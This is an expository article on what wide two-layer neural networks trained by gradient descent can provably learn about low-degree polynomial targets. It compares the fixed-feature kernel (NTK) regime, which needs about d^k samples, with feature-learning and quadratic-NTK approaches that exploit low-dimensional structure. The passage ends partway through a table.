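# What wide neural networks trained by gradient descent can provably learn about low-degree polynomials, and what feature learning adds

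## Polynomial targets, wide networks and what a learning guarantee says

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes the weights until the function fits a set of examples. We only partly understand why trained networks then predict well on inputs outside that set. One line of theory studies a problem simple enough for proofs, in which the examples come from a low-degree polynomial in a large number d of variables and the network usually has one hidden layer. The aim is to find how many examples and training steps the network needs before it predicts the polynomial on new inputs. The answer depends heavily on the network's features, the intermediate functions of the input that it combines into its output. A network whose features stay as they were at the random start needs about d^k examples for a polynomial of degree k. If the features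 adapt to the polynomial during training, and the polynomial depends on only a few directions in the input space, the number can drop to not much more than d.

### The network and its training

Most of the theorems concern the two-layer network

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), with j running from 1 to m.

Here x is a vector of d numbers. Neuron j takes the inner product of x with a weight vector wⱼ, adds a bias bⱼ and applies a fixed nonlinear function s, called the activation. A common choice is ReLU, s(t) = max(0, t). The output weight aⱼ sets how much the neuron contributes. The number m of neurons is the width, and the functions s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) are the features. Each neuron has d + 2 parameters, or 1,002 when d = 1,000.

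The squared loss on an example (x, y) is (f(x) − y)². Its average over the n training examples is the training loss, and its average over fresh examples from the same source is the test error. If the target polynomial is scaled so that its mean square is 1, always predicting 0 gives a test error of 1, and any useful network must do better.

Gradient descent repeatedly computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by using one randomly chosen example per step. Online SGD uses each example only once, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. For the same reason, it directly optimizes the test error, as *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) points out.

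### Inputs, and how to split a function by degree

Most of the literature uses one of two input distributions. Either the d coordinates of x are independent standard Gaussian variables, or x is uniform on the sphere of radius √d. The two are close for large d because the length of a Gaussian vector is usually close to √d. At d = 1000, √d is about 31.6 and the length has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Rotating the inputs leaves both distributions unchanged, so the inputs alone carry no information about which directions matter to the target, and a learner has to get that information from the labels y.

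For a Gaussian variable z, the natural way to split a function by degree uses the Hermite polynomials. After h₀ = 1, the first few are

- h₁(z) = z
- h₂(z) = (z² − 1)/√2
- h₃(z) = (z³ − 3z)/√6

They are orthonormal, which means that the average of hⱼ(z)hₖ(z) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any function g with a finite mean square is a sum of terms αₖhₖ, where αₖ is the average of g(z)hₖ(z), and the squares of the coefficients add up to the mean square of g. (Some authors leave out the square roots, and their coefficients then differ from these by factors of √k!.)

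The cube z³ equals √6 h₃(z) + 3h₁(z). Under Gaussian inputs its mean square is 15, of which 9 comes from the degree-1 term and 6 from the degree-3 term, so the linear part accounts for more than half. A learner that picks up only linear trends will therefore capture part of z³ but none of h₃. Many of the results below depend on this kind of difference.

For several variables, one uses products of Hermite polynomials, such as h₂(x₁)h₁(x₂), which has degree 3. On the sphere, spherical harmonics play the same role. Those of degree k are the polynomials of degree k that are orthogonal to every polynomial of lower degree, and when d is large, the ones that depend on a single direction are close to Hermite polynomials. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, argue that spherical harmonics are the better basis even for Gaussian inputs when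 the target depends on one direction, because the relevant symmetry is rotation. Most papers on Gaussian data still use Hermite polynomials.

### Counting coefficients

A polynomial in d variables has C(d + k − 1, k) possible monomials of degree exactly k, a count that Comon, Golub and colleagues (2008), in *Symmetric tensors and symmetric tensor rank*, derive. At d = 1000 that gives:

| Degree | Monomials in 1000 variables |
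|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500,500 |
| 3 | 167,167,000 |
| 4 | 41,917,125,250 |

The total is 42,084,793,751, or about 4.2 × 10¹⁰, and more than 99 percent of it comes from the highest degree. In general the total grows like d^k/k!.

If the target may be any polynomial of degree at most 4 (a dense polynomial), each example, even without noise, gives one linear equation in 42 billion unknown coefficients. With fewer examples than unknowns, infinitely many polynomials fit the data exactly but disagree elsewhere, and no training method or amount of computation can determine which one is the target. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) starts from the observation that arbitrary polynomials of degree p need on the order of d^p examples, so any saving must come from extra structure in the target.

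### Targets with structure

The structural assumption that theorists study most is that the target depends on only a few directions of the input x. In a single-index model the target is g(u·x), where u is an unknown unit vector, the hidden direction, and g is a function of one variable, the link function. In a multi-index model the target is g(u₁·x, …, u_r·x), with r hidden directions and a link function of r variables. The directions span the hidden subspace. Only this subspace is well defined, not the individual directions, because one can rotate them within it and change g to keep the target the same. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) also takes r to be the smallest number that works, since otherwise one could add irrelevant directions.

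The standard example will be d = 1000, degree 4 and r = 2. Specifying a plane in 1000-dimensional space takes 1,996 numbers, and a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients. About two thousand numbers therefore describe the whole target, compared with 42 billion for a dense polynomial. In principle, the number of examples needed can shrink accordingly. Bruna and Hsu give a sample size of order dr/ε² for estimating the hidden subspace to accuracy ε, using a method that lays a fine grid over all possible subspaces and keeps the one that best fits the data. The grid has exponentially many points, so nobody can run this search at d = 1000. The result shows only that this many examples contain enough information to estimate the subspace.

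A second kind of structure comes from tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several indices. A tensor is symmetric if permuting the indices does not change its entries, and a polynomial is homogeneous if all its monomials have the same degree k. Every homogeneous polynomial of degree k corresponds to exactly one symmetric tensor A with k indices. The polynomial is the sum of the tensor's entries, each multiplied by the matching variables, so for k = 3 it is the sum of A_{ijl} xᵢxⱼx_l over all i, j and l. The tensor's entries come from dividing each monomial's coefficient equally among the orderings of its indices. For example, the indices of x₁²x₂ have three orderings, 112, 121 and 211, so its tensor has the entry 1/3 in those places and 0 elsewhere.

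The simplest symmetric tensors are powers of one vector v, with entries vᵢvⱼv_l, and correspond to the polynomials (v·x)³. More generally, Robeva (2014) states in *Orthogonal Decomposition of Symmetric Tensors* that a tensor is a weighted sum of R such powers exactly when its polynomial is a weighted sum of R powers of linear functions. The smallest possible R is the symmetric rank, and a low-rank tensor target is a polynomial with small symmetric rank.

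Such a target depends on at most R directions, so it is a multi-index model too, but rank and number of directions can differ. An identity in *On tensor rank and commuting matrices* (2020) for writing a product of three linear functions as a sum of cubes gives, for the example above,

24x₁²x₂ = (2x₁ + x₂)³ − (2x₁ − x₂)³ − 2x₂³.

That expression uses three cubes for a polynomial that depends on two directions. Two cubes are not enough, because a weighted sum of two cubes of independent linear functions splits into three different linear factors over the complex numbers, while x₁²x₂ contains the factor x₁ twice. Rank and the number of hidden directions are therefore different quantities, even when bounds use the symbol r for both.

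### The parts of a guarantee

A typical theorem in this field fixes a class of targets and a training procedure, then gives a bound on the test error that holds with a stated probability over the random data and initial weights. The number of examples n that suffices for this bound is the sample complexity, and the number of neurons m is the width complexity. The time complexity is either the number of steps T or the total number of arithmetic operations, which for a two-layer network is roughly n·m·d·T if every step uses all the data.

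The main theorem of Damian and colleagues is a good specimen. The target has degree p and r hidden directions, and its matrix of average second derivatives must have rank r, so that every hidden direction leaves a trace there. A number κ measures how faint the weakest trace is. Given on the order of d²κ²r examples or more, the average absolute error in excess of the label noise is, with probability at least 0.99, at most about

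√(d r^p κ^{2p}/n) + √(r^p κ^{2p}/m) + n^{−1/4},

up to logarithmic factors. In the standard example, with κ = 1 and all constants dropped, the first condition asks for 2 million examples. The first term of the error is then about 0.09, and a width of 1,600 brings the second to 0.1. Two million is a long way below 42 billion.

*Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has since improved how the number of examples scales with d, from d² to nearly d, with a total running time of nearly d². Neither exponent can be lower, since reading d examples of d numbers each takes d² operations.

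"Nearly" here depends on a convention: Zhang and colleagues treat r and p as constants while d grows, and they ignore factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of d. By that convention, the width they need does not count as growing. For degree 4, though, the width contains the factor (log d)³³ even in the most favourable case, and at d = 1000 that factor alone exceeds 10²⁷. Their simulations use a network with four neurons. Theorems of this type reliably describe how the required resources grow with d, but they can be useless for estimating those resources at a particular d. A bound that treats r or the degree as a constant also doesn't show what happens when either is large. Montanari and Wang (2026), in *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, work at a finer scale. They let n and d grow in a fixed ratio, hold the width and the number of hidden directions constant,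 and ask at which value of n/d learning begins.

### Finding a direction and predicting the target

Some theorems guarantee only weak recovery, which is a weaker result than a small test error. Let ρ be the overlap between a neuron's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and a hidden direction u. At random initialization, ρ is about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d = 1000. Weak recovery means that training raises ρ to a constant, such as 0.2, that does not shrink as d grows. When there are several hidden directions, the usual definition requires this along every direction in the hidden subspace.

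This is real progress from 0.03, but it may be worth almost nothing for prediction. Bruna and Hsu show that the correlation between g(w·x) and g(u·x) is the sum of αₖ²ρ^k, where the αₖ are the Hermite coefficients of g. Take the degree-4 Hermite polynomial h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24 as link function. The correlation is ρ⁴, and the best prediction that any function of w·x can make has a test error of 1 − ρ⁸:

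| Overlap ρ | Lowest possible test error |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 0.996 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 |

An overlap of one half counts as weak recovery but explains less than half a percent of the target, and this share shrinks as the degree rises. Several hidden directions create a further gap because, as Zhang and colleagues stress, features that capture only some of them cannot express the target, however well one fits the output weights afterwards.

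### Why a capable network can still fail

A network large enough to represent the target may still fail to learn it, and Montanari and Wang treat the two questions separately. A two-layer network with output weights of bounded size can approximate a multi-index target, and a number of examples proportional to d would be enough if one could find the weights with the lowest training loss. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them, because the training loss is not convex and is almost flat near the starting point. For the link function h₄, the correlation ρ⁴ at a random start in 1000 dimensions is about one in a million, and its slope, 4ρ³, is about one in ten thousand. The random errors of a finite sample can easily hide the small slope that leads towards u. How flat the loss is near the start depends on the information exponent, the lowest degree of at least 1 at which the link function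 has a non-zero Hermite coefficient.

Montanari and Wang measured how much data gradient descent needs from a random start in a simple case. The target was z² of one hidden direction, the network was a single neuron with a smooth relative of ReLU, and d ranged from 1000 to 4000. Gradient descent began to succeed only around n/d = 6, as their theory predicts, whereas a specially designed algorithm can achieve weak recovery once n/d exceeds 1/2. In a longer run with d = 5000 and n/d = 17.5, the training loss fell while the test loss stayed near its initial value and the neuron remained badly aligned with the hidden direction. The alignment improved only later, so a falling training loss is poor evidence that a network has found the structure in its data.

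### Regimes of training

What gradient descent does to a wide network also depends on the factor in front of the sum over neurons. With a factor of 1/√m, each of the m neurons needs to move by only about 1/√m to change the output by a fixed amount, since the small changes add up. As m grows, these movements shrink toward zero, the features barely change, and the network behaves like its linear approximation at initialization. This is called the lazy regime, and it is described by a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). With a factor of 1/m, the neurons have to move a distance that does not shrink with the width. In this mean-field regime the features do change, and theorists track how the distribution of all the neurons evolves. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that a single neuron can learn certain smooth, non-polynomial targets from about d log d examples, while the linear approximation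 of a very wide network cannot learn them from any number of examples polynomial in d. The difficulty comes from the scaling rather than the extra neurons and should disappear with mean-field scaling, although they give only part of the proof. Mean-field arguments require unrealistically wide networks, however, and by 2022 they had yielded few explicit rates, according to Damian and colleagues.

Many of the sharper guarantees therefore rest on layer-wise training. The first stage trains only the hidden weights wⱼ. Damian and colleagues take a single gradient step, with a step size of order √d, large enough to replace the initial features, while Zhang and colleagues take several steps. The second stage freezes the hidden weights and trains only the output weights aⱼ, for which Zhang and colleagues use a separate set of examples. With the features frozen, the loss is convex in the aⱼ, so gradient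 descent reliably reaches the minimum, and the difficulty lies entirely in the first stage. A layer-wise theorem shows that gradient steps can find the hidden directions under a favourable schedule. In practice, people usually update all the layers together, and the theorem does not show that this finds the directions as efficiently.

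## Why fixed features need so many samples

In the lazy regime, a network behaves approximately like a linear model over a fixed set of features, and those features determine how many samples training needs.

### The linear approximation

Take a two-layer network without biases and with the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. Change each output weight aⱼ by a small amount αⱼ and each hidden weight vector wⱼ by a small vector vⱼ. To first order in these changes, the network becomes

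f₀(x) + (1/√m) Σⱼ αⱼ s(wⱼ·x) + (1/√m) Σⱼ aⱼ (vⱼ·x) s′(wⱼ·x).

Here f₀ is the network at initialization, s′ is the derivative of the activation, and every aⱼ and wⱼ is fixed at its random initial value. The first sum, the random-features part, comes from the output weights and combines the m features s(wⱼ·x). The second sum, the neural tangent part, comes from the hidden weights and combines md features, each the product of one input coordinate and one s′(wⱼ·x).

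Training adjusts the αⱼ and vⱼ, and the expression is linear in them. The hidden weights move, but the features in both sums stay fixed at their random initialization, so this is not feature learning. With d = 1000 and m = 10,000, there are 10,000 random features and 10 million neural tangent features. According to Misiakiewicz and Montanari, leaving out the random features makes a negligible difference in high dimension.

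They also sketch why a very wide network stays close to this approximation. To fit n labels, the weights have to move far enough to change the n predictions by the right amounts. The linear approximation gives a shortest move that achieves this. Its error is at most L times the squared length of the move, where L measures how fast the derivatives of the predictions change as the weights move. As the network gets wider with the data fixed, the shortest move keeps roughly the same length, since m moves of size 1/√m combine to a length of constant order. For a smooth activation, however, L shrinks like 1/√m. Once L is small enough, the full nonlinear network can fit the data with weights very close to those given by the linear approximation.

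Several proofs show that gradient descent with small steps reduces the training loss of a sufficiently wide network exponentially fast, and that the trained network and its linear approximation give nearly the same predictions on both the training set and fresh inputs. The required width depends on n and d, and successive papers have lowered it.

### From features to a kernel

When many settings of the αⱼ and vⱼ fit the data, gradient descent on the linear model converges to the one nearest to the starting point. The resulting predictions depend on the features only through their inner products, K(x, x′), and this function of two inputs is the kernel. The predictor has the form

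c₁K(x, x₁) + … + cₙK(x, xₙ),

with one coefficient for each training input. Kernel ridge regression computes the coefficients as c = (Kₙ + λI)⁻¹y, where Kₙ is the n × n matrix of the values K(xᵢ, xⱼ), y is the vector of labels and λ ≥ 0 penalizes large solutions. Letting λ go to zero gives the solution that gradient descent finds.

As the width grows, averages over neurons turn into expectations over a random weight vector w. Up to normalization, the two parts of the linear approximation then have the kernels

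- E[s(w·x) s(w·x′)] for random features
- (x·x′/d) E[s′(w·x) s′(w·x′)] for neural tangent features

The initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating x and x′ together changes neither kernel. On the sphere of radius √d, each kernel is therefore a function h(x·x′/d) of the inner product alone. The same is true of the NTK of a fully connected network of any depth whose initial weights are independent Gaussians. Any limit that holds for all rotation-invariant kernels therefore also applies to these networks in the lazy regime.

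### How much of the target n samples can reach

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) determined that limit for inputs drawn uniformly from the sphere in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*. The target f is the sum of f_{≤ℓ}, its best approximation by a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and the remainder f_{>ℓ}. Write ‖g‖² for the mean square of a function g, and let δ > 0 be any fixed number.

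The lower bound assumes n ≤ d^{ℓ+1−δ}. Consider all functions Σᵢ cᵢh(x·xᵢ/d), with any coefficients whatever. With probability tending to 1 as d grows, the smallest test error among them is

‖f_{>ℓ}‖² + (the smallest test error for f_{≤ℓ} alone),

up to a deviation of at most ε‖f‖‖f_{>ℓ}‖, for any ε > 0 fixed in advance. The kernel thus fits at most the part of the target of degree ℓ or less.

For the matching upper bound, n must also exceed d^ℓ log d by a growing factor, and the kernel must give enough weight to every degree up to ℓ. The test error of kernel ridge regression is then within ε(‖f‖² + τ²) of ‖f_{>ℓ}‖², where τ² is the variance of the label noise. This holds for every positive λ below a certain threshold.

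The lower bound is unusually strong in two ways. It holds for every choice of the coefficients cᵢ, even the best choice made with exact knowledge of the target, so label noise and a poor choice of loss do not explain it. It also applies to each target separately, whereas classical lower bounds usually concern the worst target in a class and may be uninformative about a simple one.

In the standard example, with d = 1000, degree 4 and two hidden directions, let the target be x₁²x₂². Its mean square under Gaussian inputs is 9. Of this, 1 comes from the constant, 4 from the degree-2 part and 4 from the degree-4 part, and for large d the sphere gives nearly the same split. Misiakiewicz and Montanari summarize results from 2022 that place the threshold for degree ℓ more precisely, at about d^ℓ/ℓ! samples. The large-d theory then predicts:

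| Samples | Parts fitted | Share of the mean square left as error |
|---|---|---|
| Well below 500,000 | Constant | 8/9 |
| Well above 500,000 and well below 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | Constant and degree 2 | 4/9 |
| Well above 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | All | 0 |

The error hardly changes between the two thresholds, even though the amount of data grows by a factor of more than 80,000. The error of a general target, plotted against log n/log d, looks like a staircase with a drop at each whole number. Close to a threshold, however, the error can rise to a peak before it falls.

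### The matching limits on width

Too few neurons cause the same kind of failure even when data are unlimited. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that if the number of neurons m lies between d^{ℓ+δ} and d^{ℓ+1−δ}, the best combination of random features has test error ‖f_{>ℓ}‖² and the best combination of neural tangent features has test error ‖f_{>ℓ+1}‖², again up to deviations that vanish as d grows. So random features fit only the part of f of degree at most ℓ, and neural tangent features fit only the part of degree at most ℓ + 1.

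With the same number of neurons m, the neural tangent model reaches one degree higher than the random features model because it has md parameters rather than m. With equal numbers of parameters, the two models reach the same degree. Fitting a degree-4 target takes more than about d⁴ neurons with random features and more than about d³ with neural tangent features. At d = 1000, even d³ is a billion neurons, ignoring constant factors.

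These width results need an activation with a nonzero Hermite component in every relevant degree. Plain ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even function, so it has no components of odd degree 3 or higher. The shifted ReLU max(0, t − t₀) meets the condition for almost every t₀.

Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that when the number of samples n and the number of neurons m are both finite, the smaller of the two determines what random features can fit. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a theorem to that effect for cases where n, m and the powers of d are well separated. For neural tangent features, they report that the test error is already close to that of the infinitely wide network once md exceeds n times a power of log(md). With 10 million samples at d = 1000, that means 10,000 neurons times a logarithmic factor, and widening the network further barely reduces the error.

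### Why one direction costs as much as all of them

The number d^ℓ comes from the kernel's rotational symmetry. The kernel K defines an operator that maps a function g to the average of K(x, x′)g(x′) over x′. Its eigenvalues measure how readily the kernel fits the corresponding eigenfunctions. The rotated copies of any nonzero spherical harmonic of degree k span all the harmonics of that degree. Since rotations leave the operator unchanged, it has the same eigenvalue on all of them. There are about d^k/k! linearly independent harmonics of degree k, and their eigenvalues add up to a bounded total, so each eigenvalue is at most of order d^{−k}.

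We can turn this symmetry into a bound by counting dimensions. The n functions K(x, xᵢ) span a space of dimension at most n. Let B be the number of independent harmonics of degree k, and choose an orthonormal basis for them. Each basis function has some share of its mean square inside the span, and the B shares add up to at most n. The distribution of the training inputs is also unchanged by rotation, so averaged over the random draw, every harmonic of degree k has the same share inside the span, which is at most n/B.

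With d = 1000 and 10 million samples, a kernel predictor can capture on average only about 0.02 percent of the squared norm of a degree-4 harmonic. This share is the same whether the harmonic depends on a single direction or involves all 1000 coordinates. The single-direction harmonic can be described with a thousand numbers, but that doesn't help the kernel predictor, because it is built from inner products between inputs, which are the same whichever harmonic is the target.

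The counting argument bounds only an average over training sets. To get a bound that holds with high probability, Ghorbani and colleagues split the matrix of kernel values by degree. For degrees above ℓ, the off-diagonal entries are so small that this part of the matrix is nearly a multiple of the identity. In effect, the label at one training input gives almost no information about the high-degree part of the target at any other input. The part of the matrix for degrees up to ℓ has rank of order d^ℓ, far below n, so fitting the low-degree part of the target resembles ordinary regression with many more samples than unknowns.

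The near-identity part acts like an additional ridge penalty, even when λ is zero. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the fitted function as the sum of a smooth piece, close to f_{≤ℓ}, and a spiky piece that makes up the difference from the labels at the training inputs and is negligible almost everywhere else. On the target x₁²x₂², a lazy network could therefore have zero training loss and still miss the entire degree-4 part.

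### Simulations in 20 to 100 dimensions

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the width limits with inputs on the sphere, random hidden weights and the shifted ReLU max(0, t − 0.5). They fitted the linear parameters by least squares, taking the smallest solution when there were more parameters than samples. They divided the error on 1,500 fresh inputs by the error of a constant predictor, so a value of 1 means the model learned nothing useful.

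One target was quadratic, the sum of the squares of the first half of the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the second half. Random features did not beat the trivial predictor on it in any dimension tried (d = 20, 30, 50 and 100). Neural tangent features did at d = 30 and d = 50, and their error appeared to approach zero as the number of samples grew. On the cubic target Σᵢ(xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ), neural tangent features did not beat the trivial predictor either, at the same two values of d. The theorems predict this pattern for widths well below d². However, these dimensions are small for a theory about large d, and the neural tangent runs stop at d = 50.

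A comparison experiment used hidden weights chosen to suit the cubic. Each weight vector pointed along a randomly chosen coordinate axis and had a random length. These weights suit the cubic because it is a sum of functions of one coordinate each, and a neuron that points along an axis also depends on only one coordinate. Least squares again set the output weights. At d = 30 and d = 50, the error was well below that of the trivial predictor.

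These weights were also fixed during the fit, so a model with fixed features can do well if the features suit the target. The ordinary random-features model does poorly because its weights are drawn without regard to direction. The cubic also depends on all d coordinates, so good features can help even when there is no small hidden subspace.

The experiment shows only that good weights exist, not that gradient descent can find them, because the experimenters chose the weights using their knowledge of the target. In 2020, Ghorbani and colleagues knew of the gradient descent result for a single neuron described earlier, but of no general result for targets with several hidden directions. Damian and colleagues proved one for polynomials in 2022.

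### When the bound is no handicap

Every method needs about d^k/k! samples to learn a dense polynomial of degree k, so rotation-invariant kernels are optimal for these targets, up to constants and exact rates. They need more samples than necessary only when the target has structure that another method could use, as in the standard example.

Depth can make the excess much larger. *Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies targets that are themselves deep networks, with L layers and the activation t^k for an even k of at least 4. The output of such a network is a polynomial of degree k^{L−1}, which is 16 for k = 4 and three layers. The paper applies the 2020 lower bound to one such target and uses the polynomial's homogeneity to extend the result from the sphere to Gaussian inputs. The infinitely wide NTK needs at least on the order of d^{k^{L−1}−η} samples to reach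 a small constant error, for any fixed η > 0. Ignoring the layers and solving for the coefficients of an arbitrary polynomial of the same degree takes about as many.

Their own algorithm recovers all the weights of the target with a number of samples whose exponent grows only like L². But the comparison with the NTK is not a fair one, because the algorithm can query the target at any input, requires several conditions on the weights, and does not train by gradient descent. The result shows that an algorithm can exploit the target's deep structure, but leaves open whether ordinary training on random examples would do so.

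### Inputs concentrated near the relevant directions

The results so far assume inputs spread evenly over all directions. Real data are rarely like that, and kernels perform well on some image datasets where the need for d^k samples would seem to rule them out. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) explain this in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* with a model in which the inputs have low-dimensional structure.

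In their model, d₀ of the d directions are signal directions, and the target depends only on these. Each signal coordinate has v times the variance of each remaining coordinate, with v ≥ 1. For smooth rotation-invariant kernels, the staircase theorem then holds with d replaced by the effective dimension

d_eff = max(d₀, d/v).

With n between about d_eff^ℓ and d_eff^{ℓ+1}, kernel ridge regression fits the part of the target of degree at most ℓ. Suppose that d = 1000 and that the two hidden directions of the standard example lie among ten signal directions. Ignoring constants, the cost of degree 4 changes as follows:

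| Variance ratio v | Effective dimension | d_eff⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10¹² |
| 10 | 100 | 10⁸ |
| 100 | 10 | 10⁴ |

At v = 10, the signal directions hold only 9 percent of the input's total variance, but the number of samples needed has already fallen by a factor of 10,000. At v = 100, they hold about half, and the kernel performs as if the other 990 coordinates were absent. The exponent changes only if v grows like a power of d. The theorem guarantees no gain if the inputs vary most in directions that are irrelevant to the target.

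If a network's hidden weights can be chosen freely, its best achievable error at a given width does not depend on v, because all the weight vectors can lie within the signal directions. The gap between such a network and a kernel therefore closes as v rises to d/d₀. These results concern only what the network can represent.

Ghorbani and colleagues also ran simulations with trained networks, using d = 1024, 16 signal directions and a target of degree 4 without a linear part. The NTK's error was much larger than that of a trained network with 4,096 neurons, and it rose quickly as the inputs became more evenly spread. When they plotted the NTK's error against log n/log d_eff, the curves for different variance ratios nearly coincided, as the theorem predicts. The trained network's error also rose as the inputs became more evenly spread, though more slowly, and they had no explanation for this.

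"When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?" then looks for the same effect in images, where the low spatial frequencies (the broad shapes rather than the fine detail) contain most of the variance and the content that determines the label. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing with d = 784, a two-layer network, its linearized versions and the corresponding kernels had similar accuracy. Adding noise to the high frequencies of both training and test images spreads the inputs more evenly. All the methods lost accuracy as the noise increased, but the kernels and linearized networks lost it much faster than the trained network.

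A second experiment replaced the low frequencies with Gaussian noise of matching mean and covariance, so that only the fine detail still carried information about the label. The NTK again fell behind, both for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The match with the theory is qualitative, since real images do not lie near a flat subspace in the way the model assumes. Still, the results suggest that a kernel's success on a dataset may depend on where the inputs vary, not only on how simple the target is. The d^k bound likewise applies to evenly spread inputs, so it is weaker than a separation that holds for every input distribution.

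## Low-rank polynomials and tensors just beyond the linear approximation

The linear approximation of a wide network keeps only the first-order effect of moving the hidden weights. The second-order effect already lets a network use fewer samples when the target is built from a few directions. If the output weights stay fixed and each hidden vector wⱼ moves by vⱼ, the next term of the Taylor expansion is

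Q(x) = (1/(2√m)) Σⱼ aⱼ s″(wⱼ·x)(vⱼ·x)².

*Beyond Linearization* (Bai and Lee, 2020) studies networks in which this term, the quadratic NTK, dominates. The activation must have a second derivative, which rules out plain ReLU, and the paper's main example is the cube of ReLU.

### Why the quadratic term favours few directions

Suppose every vⱼ is a multiple cⱼb of the same vector b. Then (b·x)² factors out:

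Q(x) = (b·x)² · (1/(2√m)) Σⱼ aⱼcⱼ² s″(wⱼ·x).

The sum on the right is a random-features model. To represent (b·x)^p, it only has to represent (b·x)^{p−2}. If the target is a sum of R such powers, one can divide the neurons into R groups and give each group its own direction. The bound on the number of samples then grows like R², which is small for a few directions but can be large for a dense polynomial, since that may need many directions.

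Q needs fewer samples because it fits pure noise poorly. If the labels are replaced by random signs εᵢ, neuron j can match them, up to constants, only through the number vⱼᵀMⱼvⱼ, where Mⱼ is the d × d matrix (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢ s″(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ. For vⱼ of a given length, this number is at most the largest singular value of Mⱼ. That singular value is about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, when the inputs are spread evenly over the sphere of radius √d and n is above d. For a model that could weight all d² entries of Mⱼ freely, the limit would be the root of the sum of their squares, about d/√n. This is larger by a factor of √d, or about 32 at d = 1000. Since both limits fall like 1/√n, the freely weighted model would need about d times as many samples to reach the same error.

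For the target (b·x)^{k+1}, with b of length 1, the construction above needs weights with Σⱼ|vⱼ|⁴ of order d^{k−1}. The gap between training and test error is then at most about

√(d^{k−1}) · √(d/n) = √(d^k/n),

so about d^k samples suffice, against d^{k+1} for the NTK. This also shows why the saving is one power of d and no more. The quadratic term adapts to b only through the factor (b·x)². Fixed features still have to fit the remaining (b·x)^{k−1}, at the usual price of d^{k−1}, and the adapted factor adds one more d.

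For a single power, Bai and Lee compared upper bounds for their method and the NTK, which does not prove a gap. Ghorbani and colleagues proved the missing lower bound for the NTK when inputs lie on the sphere. Bai and Lee did prove a gap for one quadratic target, a noisy version of x₁x₂ with coordinates ±1. The NTK provably needs on the order of d² samples there, while the quadratic term needs about d/ε² for a test loss of ε.

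They also show that the term of order q in the expansion can save a factor of d^{q−1} on polynomials of degree q or more, if the inputs are spread evenly enough. That result is about what the term can express and how well it generalizes, while their guarantee for training covers only the quadratic term.

### Getting rid of the linear term

In ordinary lazy training, Q is negligible. With m = 10,000 neurons, each neuron's movement vⱼ has length about m^{−1/2} = 0.01, which makes the linear term of order 1 and Q of order 0.01. Moving each neuron by m^{−1/4} = 0.1 raises Q to order 1, but the linear term can then reach m^{1/4} = 10 and dominate Q.

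To fix this, Bai and Lee multiply each vⱼ by an independent random sign. Q does not change, because it depends on vⱼ only through a square. The contributions to the linear term now cancel on average, leaving a remainder of order m^{−1/4}, or 0.1 for m = 10⁴. Training minimizes the loss averaged over the signs, with new signs at every step and a penalty on Σⱼ|vⱼ|⁴.

This loss is not convex, but it has no bad local minima. At any point where the gradient vanishes but the loss is higher than that of some good solution, we can add a small multiple of the good solution's weights, again with random signs. The first-order effects cancel, while the second-order effect moves the output towards that of the good solution. The loss must therefore curve downwards in at least one direction, so gradient descent with added noise can escape the point. However, without its linear term, the network can no longer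 learn dense polynomials as efficiently as the NTK does.

### A dense part and a sparse part together

Nichani, Bai and Lee (2022), in *Identifying good directions to escape the NTK regime*, kept both terms. Their target is the sum of

- any polynomial of degree at most k, scaled to mean square 1
- a sparse part Σᵢ αᵢ(βᵢ·x)^{k+1} with R terms, where |αᵢ| ≤ 1 and each βᵢ has length 1

The theorem assumes inputs on the sphere, noiseless labels and a bounded, smooth loss. Gradient descent with added noise and a special regularizer reaches test loss ε with about d^k samples, multiplied by a power of R and by the larger of 1/ε² and log d. The linear term alone would need d^{k+1} samples because of the sparse part. For the quadratic term alone, the known bound is about R²d^k samples. Writing the dense part as a sum of powers can take far more than d terms.

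The standard example fits this form with k = 3, because

12x₁²x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)⁴ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴ − 2x₁⁴ − 2x₂⁴.

Ignoring constants, the number of samples needed drops from 10¹² to 10⁹. Adding an arbitrary cubic polynomial in all 1000 variables to the target, with its 167 million coefficients of degree 3, would not change that order of magnitude. But for x₁²x₂² alone, 10⁹ is about 500 times the 2 million samples in the theorem of Damian and colleagues.

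To keep the two terms from interfering, Nichani and colleagues looked at which movements of the weights disturb the linear term. Let φ(x) be the vector of all md neural tangent features. Its covariance matrix E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] has one eigenvalue for each of md perpendicular directions in weight space. The eigenvalue is the mean square change in the linear term, over fresh inputs, when the weights move a unit distance in that direction. The directions fall into three groups:

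| Eigenvalues | Number of directions | Effect of moving there |
|---|---|---|
| Large | About d^k | Fits any polynomial of degree at most k |
| Medium, from about d^{−k} down to d^{−2k+1} | From about d^{k+1} to d^{2k} at each level | Large movements make test predictions explode |
| Small, about 1/m on average | Nearly all of the md | Large movements barely affect the linear term |

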